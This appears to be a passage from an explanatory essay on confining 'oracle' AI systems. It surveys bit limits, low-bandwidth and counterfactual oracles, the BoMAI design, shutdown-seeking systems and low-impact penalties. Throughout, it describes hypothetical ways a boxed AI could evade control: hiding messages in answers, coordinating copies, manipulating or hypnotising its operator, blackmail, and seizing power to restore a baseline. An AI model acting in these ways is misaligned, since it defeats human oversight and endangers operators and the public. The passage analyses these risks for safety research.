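The count of possible outputs has to include everything the oracle can vary. If it can choose which second of a ten-minute window to reply in, a yes-or-no answer has 1,200 possible forms and can carry more than 10 bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) removed this choice of timing with a filter that accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly the ten-minute mark.

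The number of possible transcripts multiplies with each answer. If each of *k* answers carries *b* bits, there are 2ᵇ ways to give each answer and 2ᵏᵇ possible transcripts. Ten answers of ten bits give 2¹⁰⁰ transcripts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One person working full time could review all 1,024 possibilities for a single answer in about six months, spending an hour on each. Reviewing all the transcripts at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

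A hundred bits is also enough for a short message, such as a threat or an offer. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At that rate, 100 bits could encode a sentence of roughly 80 to 170 letters.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a trade-off between longer answers and more questions. An oracle that gives a probability to three digits has more room to hide a message than one that answers yes or no, but its users may need fewer follow-up questions. One ten-bit answer and ten yes-or-no answers allow the same number of possible transcripts, 1,024.

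### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a design called the low-bandwidth oracle around such a limit. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs, called *e*, would eventually lead to its release, that release earns it the highest possible reward, and that it is clever enough to find *e*. They reason that a design that works in this case will also work for weaker systems. An ordinary oracle in this position would print *e*.

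The proposed solution is to prevent the oracle from printing *e*. The operators draw up a list *L* of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle can print nothing else. In the most extreme version, *L* contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit every message shorter than that.

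Next, they need a reward that makes the oracle choose a good answer from the list. Suppose *L* is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the final rank of the company the oracle named. With five companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the second best earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns nothing. The operators read the answer, act on it if they like, watch the market for a week and pay the reward. That ends the episode, the bounded stretch of interaction that the reward covers.

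The reward can also depend on people's judgment. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have the oracle pick the most promising research project from a list, fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The hospital could do this with a list of 1,024 compounds by testing the oracle's choice alongside a random one.

Some questions are unsuitable because giving the answer can make it true. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a company, they may buy its shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want questions whose best answer is the same whether the oracle names it or prints a blank. Asking which of 1,024 compounds shrinks tumours most in mice should pass this test. Asking which of 16 drugs doctors will prescribe most next year probably would not, because if doctors trusted the oracle, it could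 make any of the 16 the most prescribed by naming it.

The safety claim depends on three conditions:

- No answer on the list can lead to the oracle's release.
- The list is the oracle's only way of affecting the world.
- The oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode.

Without the last condition, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe but together let it escape. If all three conditions hold, safety doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is or how strongly its goals favor escape, which is an advantage over designs that require benign goals.

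Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily good at finding a message that frees it, but they also assume that people can recognize which messages won't. They call it highly unlikely that "yes" or "no" would free the system, which seems fair, but they give no method for finding a larger *K*. Babcock and colleagues listed how much information can pass safely among their questions for future research.

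Escape is also the only bad outcome in the model. Every answer that doesn't release the oracle leads to the same harmless end state, so the list could include a compound that destroys the liver without affecting the safety claim.

### When one bit is too many

Limiting how many bits an oracle can output restricts how many courses of action it can choose between, but not how bad any of them is. Suppose governments ask an oracle whether a new vaccine is safe, and agree to give it to 8 billion people if the answer is yes. The answer is one bit, but a wrong yes could kill a large share of humanity. If a yes only leads to a trial on 20 volunteers, the answer is still one bit, but a wrong yes can kill at most 20 people.

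*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a similar distinction in computer security. A small, fixed amount of leaked information, such as a stolen password, can compromise some systems, while others are compromised only by a sufficiently fast, continuous leak, such as a pirated live broadcast. The survey therefore objects to judging every covert channel by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. An oracle can probably do damage with a fixed amount of information, so a limit of one bit per day would delay the damage without preventing it.

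The readers can protect themselves by writing down in advance what they will do after each possible answer, and asking the question only if they could accept any of those actions, even if an enemy chose which one. Christiano allows just one bit so that people can consider everything the system could do. They can do this for two answers and perhaps, with six months of work, for 1,024.

### One bad entry on the list

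When the answers are compounds, the people who draw up the list have to judge each one, and they will make mistakes. Suppose only one in 2,000 of the compounds that pass their checks is toxic.

| Compounds on the list | Bits | Chance that at least one is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 40% |
| 32,768 | 15 | over 99.99% |

A compound picked at random from the list has a 0.05% chance of being toxic, however long the list is. A hostile oracle that knows more chemistry than the people who made the list will name a toxic compound whenever the list contains one. With 1,024 entries, the oracle is about 800 times as likely as a random pick to choose a toxic compound.

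If the reward depends on how much the tumour shrinks, and the most toxic compounds shrink tumours the most, an oracle that only maximizes its reward will pick the same entry as a hostile one. Comparing that entry with a random compound doesn't help, because the random compound would shrink the tumour less.

### Safe answers that combine badly

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are safe individually may be unsafe in pairs. In their example, the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message,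 and both gain when somebody reads it.

Goguen and Meseguer set aside a related difficulty, which they call the aggregation problem, in which someone works out forbidden information from several permitted pieces. An oracle might, for example, give ten answers that each look harmless but together describe a poison.

One precaution, also listed in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017), is to reset the oracle after each question. This doesn't reduce the number of possible transcripts, and the researcher's questions can restore what the reset erased. If the researcher types "compound 14 damaged the liver, so what should we try next?", the oracle learns what an earlier copy recommended and what happened as a result.

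Christiano tried to get a long answer safely out of one-bit replies. He imagined a hostile "genie" that cares more about being released into another world than about harming this one. It submits a mathematical proof to a filter, which checks the proof and tells people only whether it is valid. They release the genie if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails, then ask a fresh genie the next question. They first ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until a genie succeeds. Then they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 10, and so on until they have spelled out the whole proof.

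Christiano wanted to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among correct answers, since one of them might contain a hidden threat or a trick. In his procedure, a genie can't fake a valid proof, so it can only lie by withholding one, which would get it destroyed. If every genie does its best, the procedure ends with the first proof in a fixed order that any of them can find, and no genie chooses which proof comes out. That proof might still be thousands of bits long, so the number of bits is only an upper limit on an oracle's control.

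Commenters replied that the genies might coordinate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. They could all withhold the innocent proofs, so that the people would find a longer one with a message hidden in it. Christiano answered that a genie that cared most about its own fate would not accept destruction for the sake of the others. But he later conceded in an edit to his post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Operators would therefore be wise to assume that an oracle controls every bit of the transcript, and to limit the total number of bits as well as the number per answer.

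### What a limit on bits can guarantee

The best argument for such a limit is that people can measure bits even where they can't measure harm. The harm formulas require a causal model, a baseline and a number for how well off each patient is. A limit on bits only requires counting the entries on a list and the number of answers. The hospital can build a printer that accepts only a ten-bit code and looks up the matching text, and can test it before asking the first question. Two inspectors would get the same count even if they disagreed about what a good life is or about the oracle's goals.

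There is also a link between bits and harm, which a short calculation brings out, though none of these papers gives it. Suppose that an answer picked at random from a list of *n* would lead to a disaster with probability *p*. Then an oracle that picks the worst answer causes the disaster with probability at most *np*, because *p* is the average over *n* answers and no single answer can contribute more than the whole sum. An oracle with *b* bits can therefore multiply the risk by at most 2ᵇ:

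| Bits | Greatest possible risk if a random answer carries a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 31,250 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 or more | no guarantee |

Somebody still has to estimate *p*, which depends on how people would respond to random answers and not on the oracle's goals or intelligence. Keeping the risk below 1% for a 100-bit transcript would require *p* to be less than about one in 10³², which nobody could establish.

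The guarantee also assumes that the operators have found every channel. Limiting a printer to ten bits gives little protection if the oracle can send a thousand through the power cable. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

A strict limit may make a system too much less useful to be practical, even where the limit would work. Babcock and colleagues classify restricting a system to a small number of yes-or-no answers as "heavy containment", and they expect developers in a race to reject it because anyone who used it would fall behind. The hospital would have to give up on getting new molecules from the system, since naming one that nobody has considered might take about 200 bits, far too many for the calculation to guarantee anything.

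## Can safety be defined by what the system has reason to do?

An oracle that names new molecules must output too many bits for any safety guarantee based on counting them. Some researchers therefore leave the channel open and try to remove the system's reasons for misusing it. On this kind of definition, a confined system is safe if the score it expects for an answer does not depend on anything the answer causes outside the box. This wording is a generalization, because each proposal describes a particular machine and set-up.

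### Predictions that come true because people hear them

Rewarding an oracle for accurate predictions can give it a reason to interfere with the world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, or a fixed point, if it comes true because people hear it. More than one forecast can turn out to be correct, as with the oracle that pushes up a share price by naming the company, so the oracle can choose which one to make.

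Suppose the hospital asks how likely a drug trial is to run to the end. If the oracle answers 60%, everyone carries on and the chance is 60%. If it answers 5%, volunteers drop out, the funder leaves, and the chance falls to 5%. Both answers are accurate, but they score differently. A common scoring method counts a finished trial as 1 and an abandoned one as 0, then squares the difference from the forecast. An accurate forecast of probability *p* has an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.24 for the 60% answer and 0.0475 for the 5% answer, so the oracle scores better by giving the answer that makes the trial likely to fail.

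Rubi and Johannes worry about the same preference on a larger scale. Human life is hard to predict, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

An oracle that adds up its score over many questions also has a reason to influence what people ask next. If it gains from every correct answer, it does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and if it only loses from mistakes, it does best when people stop asking. It might therefore give a worse answer now so that later questions are easier or fewer. For example, the hospital's oracle could call a promising but poorly understood compound hopeless so that the researchers would go back to one whose effects it could predict easily.

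### Can an oracle do without goals?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, disputes a common argument for oracles, that a machine that only answers questions needs no goals and so can't have bad ones. Someone who glances at her watch and says "7:30" may not feel that she wants anything, but she wanted to answer, and she relied on her brain, a watch she had bought and the ability to turn her head, which she learned as a baby. An oracle likewise has to choose which facts to gather, how to search, and which of all possible replies to print. An oracle that does this better than any person is searching very hard for something, whatever one calls it. Yudkowsky mentions a badly built oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions it can answer quickly.

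He also considers a system whose goal is to affect the world only by talking to its programmers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. This fails because the system can't avoid the penalty. The gravity of its spinning hard drive moves things outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron, and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. Every option then scores minus infinity, so the goal gives the system no reason to choose one over another.

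Yudkowsky argues that specifying an oracle's goal is a hard problem, not that building an oracle is impossible. The best-known proposals for removing an oracle's reasons to interfere start from his first point, since they assume a system that searches hard for a high score. They avoid the hard-drive problem because they change who scores the system and when, rather than penalizing outside effects.

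### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, start with an oracle that its operators always switch off before anybody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it gains nothing by answering well either, so it is trivially safe. Their "counterfactual oracle" gives it a reason to answer well by adding a lottery:

1. The operators ask about a measurable quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months.
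2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*.
3. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits until *F* is known, compares it with *o* and pays the reward.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the forecaster reports what it really expects. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². Since only erasures count, the best answer is *o* = E[*F* | erasure], the average value of *F* in cases where nobody reads the forecast. In those cases the forecast can't influence *F*, so the oracle has nothing to gain from a self-fulfilling one.

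Suppose the hospital asks how many of 100 volunteers will still be in a trial after six months. If nobody hears a forecast, 60 will. Hearing a forecast of 60 would encourage ten more to stay, and hearing a forecast of 0 would make everyone leave. Let the score be 1 − ((*F* − *o*)/100)², or 0 for a reply without a number, and let erasures happen once in 100 questions.

| Answer | Reward for an ordinary oracle, whose answers people read | Score after an erasure | Expected reward for a counterfactual oracle |
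|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| "0" | 1 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| A message that talks the reader into giving full marks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary oracle does best by emptying the trial or winning over its reader, while the counterfactual oracle does best by answering "60", which the hospital reads 99 times in 100.

That answer is still wrong about what will happen, because 70 volunteers stay once they have heard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error went to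 zero in episodes where the forecast was erased, but not in the others, where the profit formula implies an average squared error of about 19.

The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only after an erasure. With one erasure in 100 questions, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Replying to a question from Christiano, Armstrong concludes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that a plain sequence predictor, which only learns to continue a series of data, could replace the reward-seeking system. The design therefore doesn't depend on giving the oracle a reward to pursue.

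### What the erasures don't cover

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer and that the scorer can mark the answer without human help. They say that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

The hospital's original request for a new molecule is harder still, because scoring it would require an automatic laboratory to make and test the compound without anyone reading the recipe. The answer would then have physical effects during an erasure, so the argument that it can't influence the result would no longer hold.

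Repeating a question causes another problem. Suppose an erasure hides one oracle's answer and the hospital asks a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict that people will read the second one's reply, and its best answer would take their reaction into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out repeating a question after an erasure, but Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do it anyway, perhaps in different words.

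They add that two companies with separate counterfactual oracles would have this problem even if neither repeated a question. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast, but takes into account that people read the other's. In the example of the company that would have made a profit of 6, suppose people have read one oracle's forecast of 6. The other oracle should then forecast 7.8. If the first oracle updates its forecast in turn, it should give 8.88, and the second should then give 9.53. The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast.

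### A sealed room with a person in it

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. A person inside the box with it grades its answers.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The next episode starts when an operator comes back and the door locks.

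A capable reinforcement learner could get the most reward by taking over the world and controlling its own reward signal. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI to avoid this standard danger. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room. By then it has received all of that reward, so power outside the room can't increase it.

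They call such a set-up "properly unambitious", but the term applies only to the outside world. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room if this raises its score.

To be unambitious, the system must also believe that outside events can't help it, and it has to learn its beliefs from experience. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that changes the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. In one model of the world, the reward is the number the operator typed, and in another it is whatever number the cell holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit all the evidence, but the second gives BoMAI a reason to influence events outside. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

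Their solution relies on memory. BoMAI considers a huge number of possible world-models, each a computer program, and plans with whichever is most probable. Before BoMAI sees any evidence, a model's weight is proportional to

*β*^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use to work out what happens during an episode, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes costs nothing. A good model only has to follow the room during an episode, since it can work out the effects on the outside world afterwards. A model that also follows the outside world should need more cells. If *β* is 1/2, ten extra cells make its starting weight about 1,000 times smaller.

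### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number the operator types is such a feature, but a memory cell that someone could alter next week is not. An agent is unambitious if it plans with a benign model.

The safety result rests on these assumptions:

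- The true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any model that is not benign, but predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour almost perfectly, uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

From these they prove that

lim P(from some episode onward, BoMAI's model is always benign) = 1 as *β* → 0

With a strong enough memory penalty, BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious and stays so, except with a chance of failure that can be made as small as desired. BoMAI also provably comes to earn at least as much reward as a human "mentor", who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. It is therefore not trivially safe in the way that a machine printing blank pages is.

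The mentor is there partly for safety. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about an earlier version, Cohen wrote that the automatic methods of exploration he had considered were unsafe, because a sufficiently curious agent would try killing everyone to check whether that was an unexpected way to get high reward.

The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is unambitious, and it doesn't cover earlier episodes. In the discussion under Cohen's post, Christiano argued that this kind of safety in the limit is easier to prove than it looks if one assumes nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. A bad model loses weight each time it predicts wrongly, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times, but one of those times might be fatal. Cohen replied that he had designed the system so that the proof wouldn't depend on dangerous trial and error.

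Christiano also showed how late a guarantee might take effect. The first version of BoMAI penalized slow models. He calculated that this penalty might do nothing until the number of episodes exceeded a "busy beaver" number, the longest that any program of a given size can run before stopping. For the size in his calculation, about a trillion, that number is far too large to write out. Cohen accepted the problem, and the published version penalizes memory use instead.

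For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, probably before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but they call it hand-waving.

Their evidence for the memory assumption is also limited. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and such tasks are far removed from models of the whole world.

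Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. A commenter called cousin_it won one of the prizes Cohen offered for criticism by suggesting that BoMAI might simulate agents that suffer. The definition of "unambitious" doesn't count harm to minds inside the computer.

### What BoMAI might do to the operator

Cohen's original post called the whole system "benign". The commenter Wei Dai objected that it would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that hypnosis or something like it would be the best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. For example, BoMAI might persuade the operator of a world view in which he ought to be generous to the machine. The operator might then spread this world view outside, even though BoMAI gained nothing from that. Cohen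 later changed the title to "unambitious" because that was what he had formally shown, though he suspected the system would also be benign.

Wei Dai also described a case in which the box creates a bad incentive. An operator types in his symptoms and asks if he needs emergency treatment. If he does, a truthful "yes" will make him leave and end the reward, so BoMAI will answer "no". This incentive comes from the same rule that removes BoMAI's interest in the outside world. Cohen conceded that the system suits only tasks an operator can reward without leaving.

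Cohen and colleagues argue informally that an unambitious system is also benign in the everyday sense. They admit that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correct ones. They don't consider this dangerous, because a team that finds a fault in a convincing proposal can ask for a new one, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. The team learns from each round, so it should become harder to fool.

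They worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening to damage the outside world, and it would have no reason to call off the threat because it doesn't care what happens there. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves, so BoMAI could hardly make a credible threat.

In the forum discussion, Cohen also argued that BoMAI might well make an operator devoted to it, but would have no reason to help that person gain the skills to take over the world. He thought a catastrophe would have to be an unintended side effect, which he considered much less likely than one planned by a superintelligent system. To catch manipulation, he suggested dividing the room in half and having a second operator watch the first, with no power except to end the episode. Wei Dai thought that adjusting the design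 after each failure would increase the chance of eventually hitting on a catastrophic form of manipulation.

Cohen's argument about side effects seems right, but it sets a low standard for safety, because by "dangerous" he means dangerous to humanity as a whole. Suppose a cancer researcher sits in the room and rewards the most convincing recipe. If he misses that the recipe causes liver damage, patients may die in the first trial. For Cohen, this is a failure people can learn from, but the hospital would call it unsafe. Nor can the researcher realistically prevent the harm by doing nothing after he leaves the room, because the hospital sent him in to bring out a recipe and use it.

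### A system whose goal is to be switched off

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown the system's main goal. He credits Martin and colleagues, and Goldstein and Robinson, with earlier versions of the idea. The system also gets a second goal, such as answering questions, to pursue when it can't achieve the first. A system too weak to reach its off switch therefore answers questions, while one capable enough to be dangerous reaches the switch and turns itself off.

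Conitzer would put the system inside two nested sandboxes with a shutdown button between them. The builders would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one weak enough that any ability worth worrying about would let the system out. For example, they could set up a public website that turns the system off as soon as anyone visits it. A system that could manipulate a researcher into making dangerous chemicals could surely get him to open a web page, and so achieve its main goal of being shut down. The builders could also set puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating a person, and give the system access to the button if it solves them.

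This reverses the idea behind BoMAI. Something outside the inner sandbox does improve the system's score, but the builders have made it harmless and easy to reach.

The goal needs careful wording. A system could make sure it stays off by blowing up the world, or by creating other AI systems before shutting down to keep it off. If the button didn't switch it off, the system might gather resources so it could keep pressing the button. Conitzer would therefore ask for a quick and graceful shutdown, though he admits this is hard to specify precisely.

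He gives an informal theorem that people would never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous combination of abilities, the following were true:

- Some weaker combination is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People test a system of intermediate strength before they build the dangerous one.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

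The proof takes only a few lines because these assumptions supply nearly everything it needs. Conitzer calls them "rather strong" and says that stating them shows how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. The builders would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and progress could not make large jumps. Today's language models also don't simply pursue whatever goal someone writes into a prompt, because their training shapes what they do.

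The last assumption may be the weakest. If the hospital's oracle kept switching itself off, the staff would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the oracle worked again. Conitzer expects such pressure, especially among competing developers. He also considers a system that works well for years and finds the switch only after people have come to depend on it, so that the shutdown itself would cause harm. He recommends puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves, and he treats the scheme as an addition to other safety methods.

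### Does the system want what it is paid for?

All these designs assume that the system pursues the goal its builders intended. Rubi and Johannes explain why training might not produce such a system. Suppose an oracle learns from historical data, in which its predictions never affected the outcome. One version might ignore its influence on outcomes, while another would use it whenever it could. Both would do equally well in training, so the builders could not tell from the scores which one they had.

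Rubi and Johannes call the first version "consequence-blind". They think it is ideal for safety but unlikely to appear by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, where the oracle optimizes only its current prediction. Training may well produce this by default, but they say no current method can guarantee or test for it.

Even a myopic oracle might look beyond the current question if it reasons about copies of itself. It could conclude that other copies will probably make the same choice it does, and that they would all score better if each gave slightly manipulative answers that made the others' questions easier. Conitzer similarly worries that shutdown-seeking systems might help each other switch off before pressing their own buttons.

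He also doubts that reading a system's work only after it has shut down makes the work safe, which is a concern for the counterfactual oracle. The system might think there was some chance that people were reading its work before the shutdown. It would then have a reason to include a message that tricked them into restarting it outside the box.

### Harm without a motive

If one of these designs works perfectly, the benefit could be large. With the list of 1,024 compounds, an oracle whose choice is unrelated to toxicity is about 800 times less likely than a hostile one to name a toxic compound.

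But most of that benefit disappears if, as before, the toxic compounds happen to score higher. An indifferent oracle can also be wrong about chemistry.

Indifference has another drawback. Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle cares about the consequences of its answers as its users do, so that it would warn them if they were about to lose something valuable. A system that cares only about its score has no reason to warn them unless the score rewards it. If the researcher asks only about the tumour, such an oracle has no more reason to mention the liver than to hide it.

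These definitions also don't restrict the people who read the answers. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* pointed out that even an oracle with good values could cause havoc if someone asked it how to take over the world and got an answer that worked. An oracle with no interest in the outside world would have no reason of its own to refuse.

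## Can safety be defined as low impact on the world?

An oracle that is indifferent to the outside world has no reason to avoid damaging it. Some researchers have tried to give it one by lowering its score when it changes things. By this definition, a confined system is safe if the world turns out much as it would have without the system.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI with the goal "cure this person's cancer". A powerful system could achieve that by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Its builders could add a ban on killing, then a ban on imprisoning people, then a clause about happiness and free will, but they would need a longer list as the system became more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to avoid this by restricting the system to small changes of any kind, so that nobody has to foresee which changes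 would be bad.

### A goal minus a penalty

They give the system the goal

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* is an impact penalty that grows with how much the system changes the world, and *μ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. The task score *u* has a maximum that the system can nearly reach without much effort. The penalty has no maximum, so a large enough impact always costs more than the task can earn.

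Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make this precise, they have the "on" signal travel along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what it expects if the signal got through with what it expects if it didn't. They would also put the AI in a box, to hide from people whether it is running rather than to stop it from acting. This is meant to ensure that the AI's mere existence changes as little as possible.

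One way to measure the difference is to choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. If *V* is one complete set of readings, the penalty is

*R* = max |P(*V* given on) − P(*V* given off)|

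where the maximum is over all possible sets of readings.

The AI compares probabilities because it can't avoid having some effect on everything. Suppose it serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this changes his vote and decides a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as a high impact, since any small thing could have decided the result. If the AI couldn't predict how the breakfast would affect his vote, its probabilities and the penalty hardly change.

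Taking the maximum is a poor choice when the future is very uncertain. Suppose a thousand sets of readings are equally likely with the AI off, and a completely different thousand are equally likely with it on. The largest difference in probability is only 0.001, even though the two futures don't overlap at all. Adding up the differences, as Armstrong had done in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), gives 2, the highest value possible.

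The other main measure is how much an observer would learn from being told that the AI was on. In the 2012 post, Armstrong compared a superintelligent AI to the chess computer Deep Blue. He couldn't predict the moves of a game against it, but he knew he would lose, because the machine's goal was the most important fact about the game. Conversely, if an AI has little impact, knowing that it exists should barely change anyone's expectations. In simplified notation, Armstrong and Levinstein write

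*R* = max |E[*v* given the facts, on] − E[*v* given the facts, off]|

where *v* runs through a large set of utility functions for the whole world, and "the facts" through many sets of other information. The set should cover more or less everything people care about. They suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, might select it, but then the system under test could be helping to write the test.

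They also consider equating low impact with being undetectable. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Their formula calculates the share of all future data that an ideal observer would need to have ten-to-one evidence that the AI had been on, or that it had been off. A larger share means a smaller impact, so the formula must be inverted to serve as a penalty. But an AI could still do harm that nobody can detect, like a pesticide whose victims can't be distinguished within the ordinary death rate.

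### Would a low-impact system seize power?

Armstrong's 2012 post started an argument on LessWrong about whether such a penalty would make an AI more dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would. He expected the AI to spread nanotechnology across the world to force events back to where they would have been without it. He thought that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize would obviously produce something that would "exert lots and lots of power".

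Paul Christiano shared his pessimism about the proposal but disagreed with this objection, because the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 can be better than doing nothing. The penalty therefore only has to be above 1 for massive nanotechnology and below 1 for some useful actions.

Yudkowsky answered with a story. Someone asks an oracle whether a program will ever stop. The oracle prints "YES", and seeing the word makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have hit Florida. When the oracle realizes this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

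Christiano replied that the oracle couldn't know this. A hurricane depends on an enormous number of small events, most of them unpredictable, so its probability is the same after the sneeze as before. The penalty depends on the AI's own probabilities, so the sneeze isn't penalized.

A commenter called wedrifid then constructed a case in which the oracle could foresee the effects of its answer. The program stops only if a certain theorem is true, and the theorem leads to a new technology for producing energy, so printing "YES" will predictably change the world. Refusing to answer may be worse, because it shows people that the answer matters. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said his own example would have been an answer that makes a researcher leave his partner, after which the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

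The dispute turns on what the penalty measures. The following figures are invented, for a task worth at most 1:

| Plan | Task score | Total if only the final state counts | Total if the worst moment counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Print the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 | 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 |
| Print the answer, seize control and restore the world | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 |

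If the penalty depends only on the final outcome, Yudkowsky is right that the takeover is the best plan. Armstrong replied in the thread by proposing to penalize the largest deviation at any moment, so that putting things back afterwards would not reduce the penalty. Doing nothing is then the best plan, but only if at least one of the variables registers the nanotechnology, and Armstrong admitted that this condition was his main worry.

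His set-up also partly answers wedrifid's claim that silence has consequences. In the baseline case, a random event erases the output. A blank page from the oracle looks the same as an erasure, so people react to both in the same way. But an oracle that can foresee the effects of every useful answer will always print the blank page, so Christiano's defence mostly turns a dangerous system into a trivially safe one.

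Christiano proposed getting an answer out by penalizing the AI only for its effects on the world outside the box during the next hour. The AI writes its answer into a protected piece of memory. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything else in the box, and after an hour they take out the answer and read it. The penalty doesn't cover what people do with the answer, because that happens after the hour is over.

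Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from giving the AI a goal that ends after an hour, limiting its output to a fixed number of bits, and blowing up the computer. Christiano called it a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had brought it up only to show that butterfly effects were not a problem. He was very sceptical that anyone could stop the AI from choosing its answer maliciously. wedrifid thought such an oracle would itself operate more or less safely, except for the bits it output and what people would do with them.

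*Low impact*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes other ways an AI could keep the world at its baseline. It could edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or set up a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. After curing cancer, it could kill enough people to keep the annual death rate constant.

### Which world to compare with

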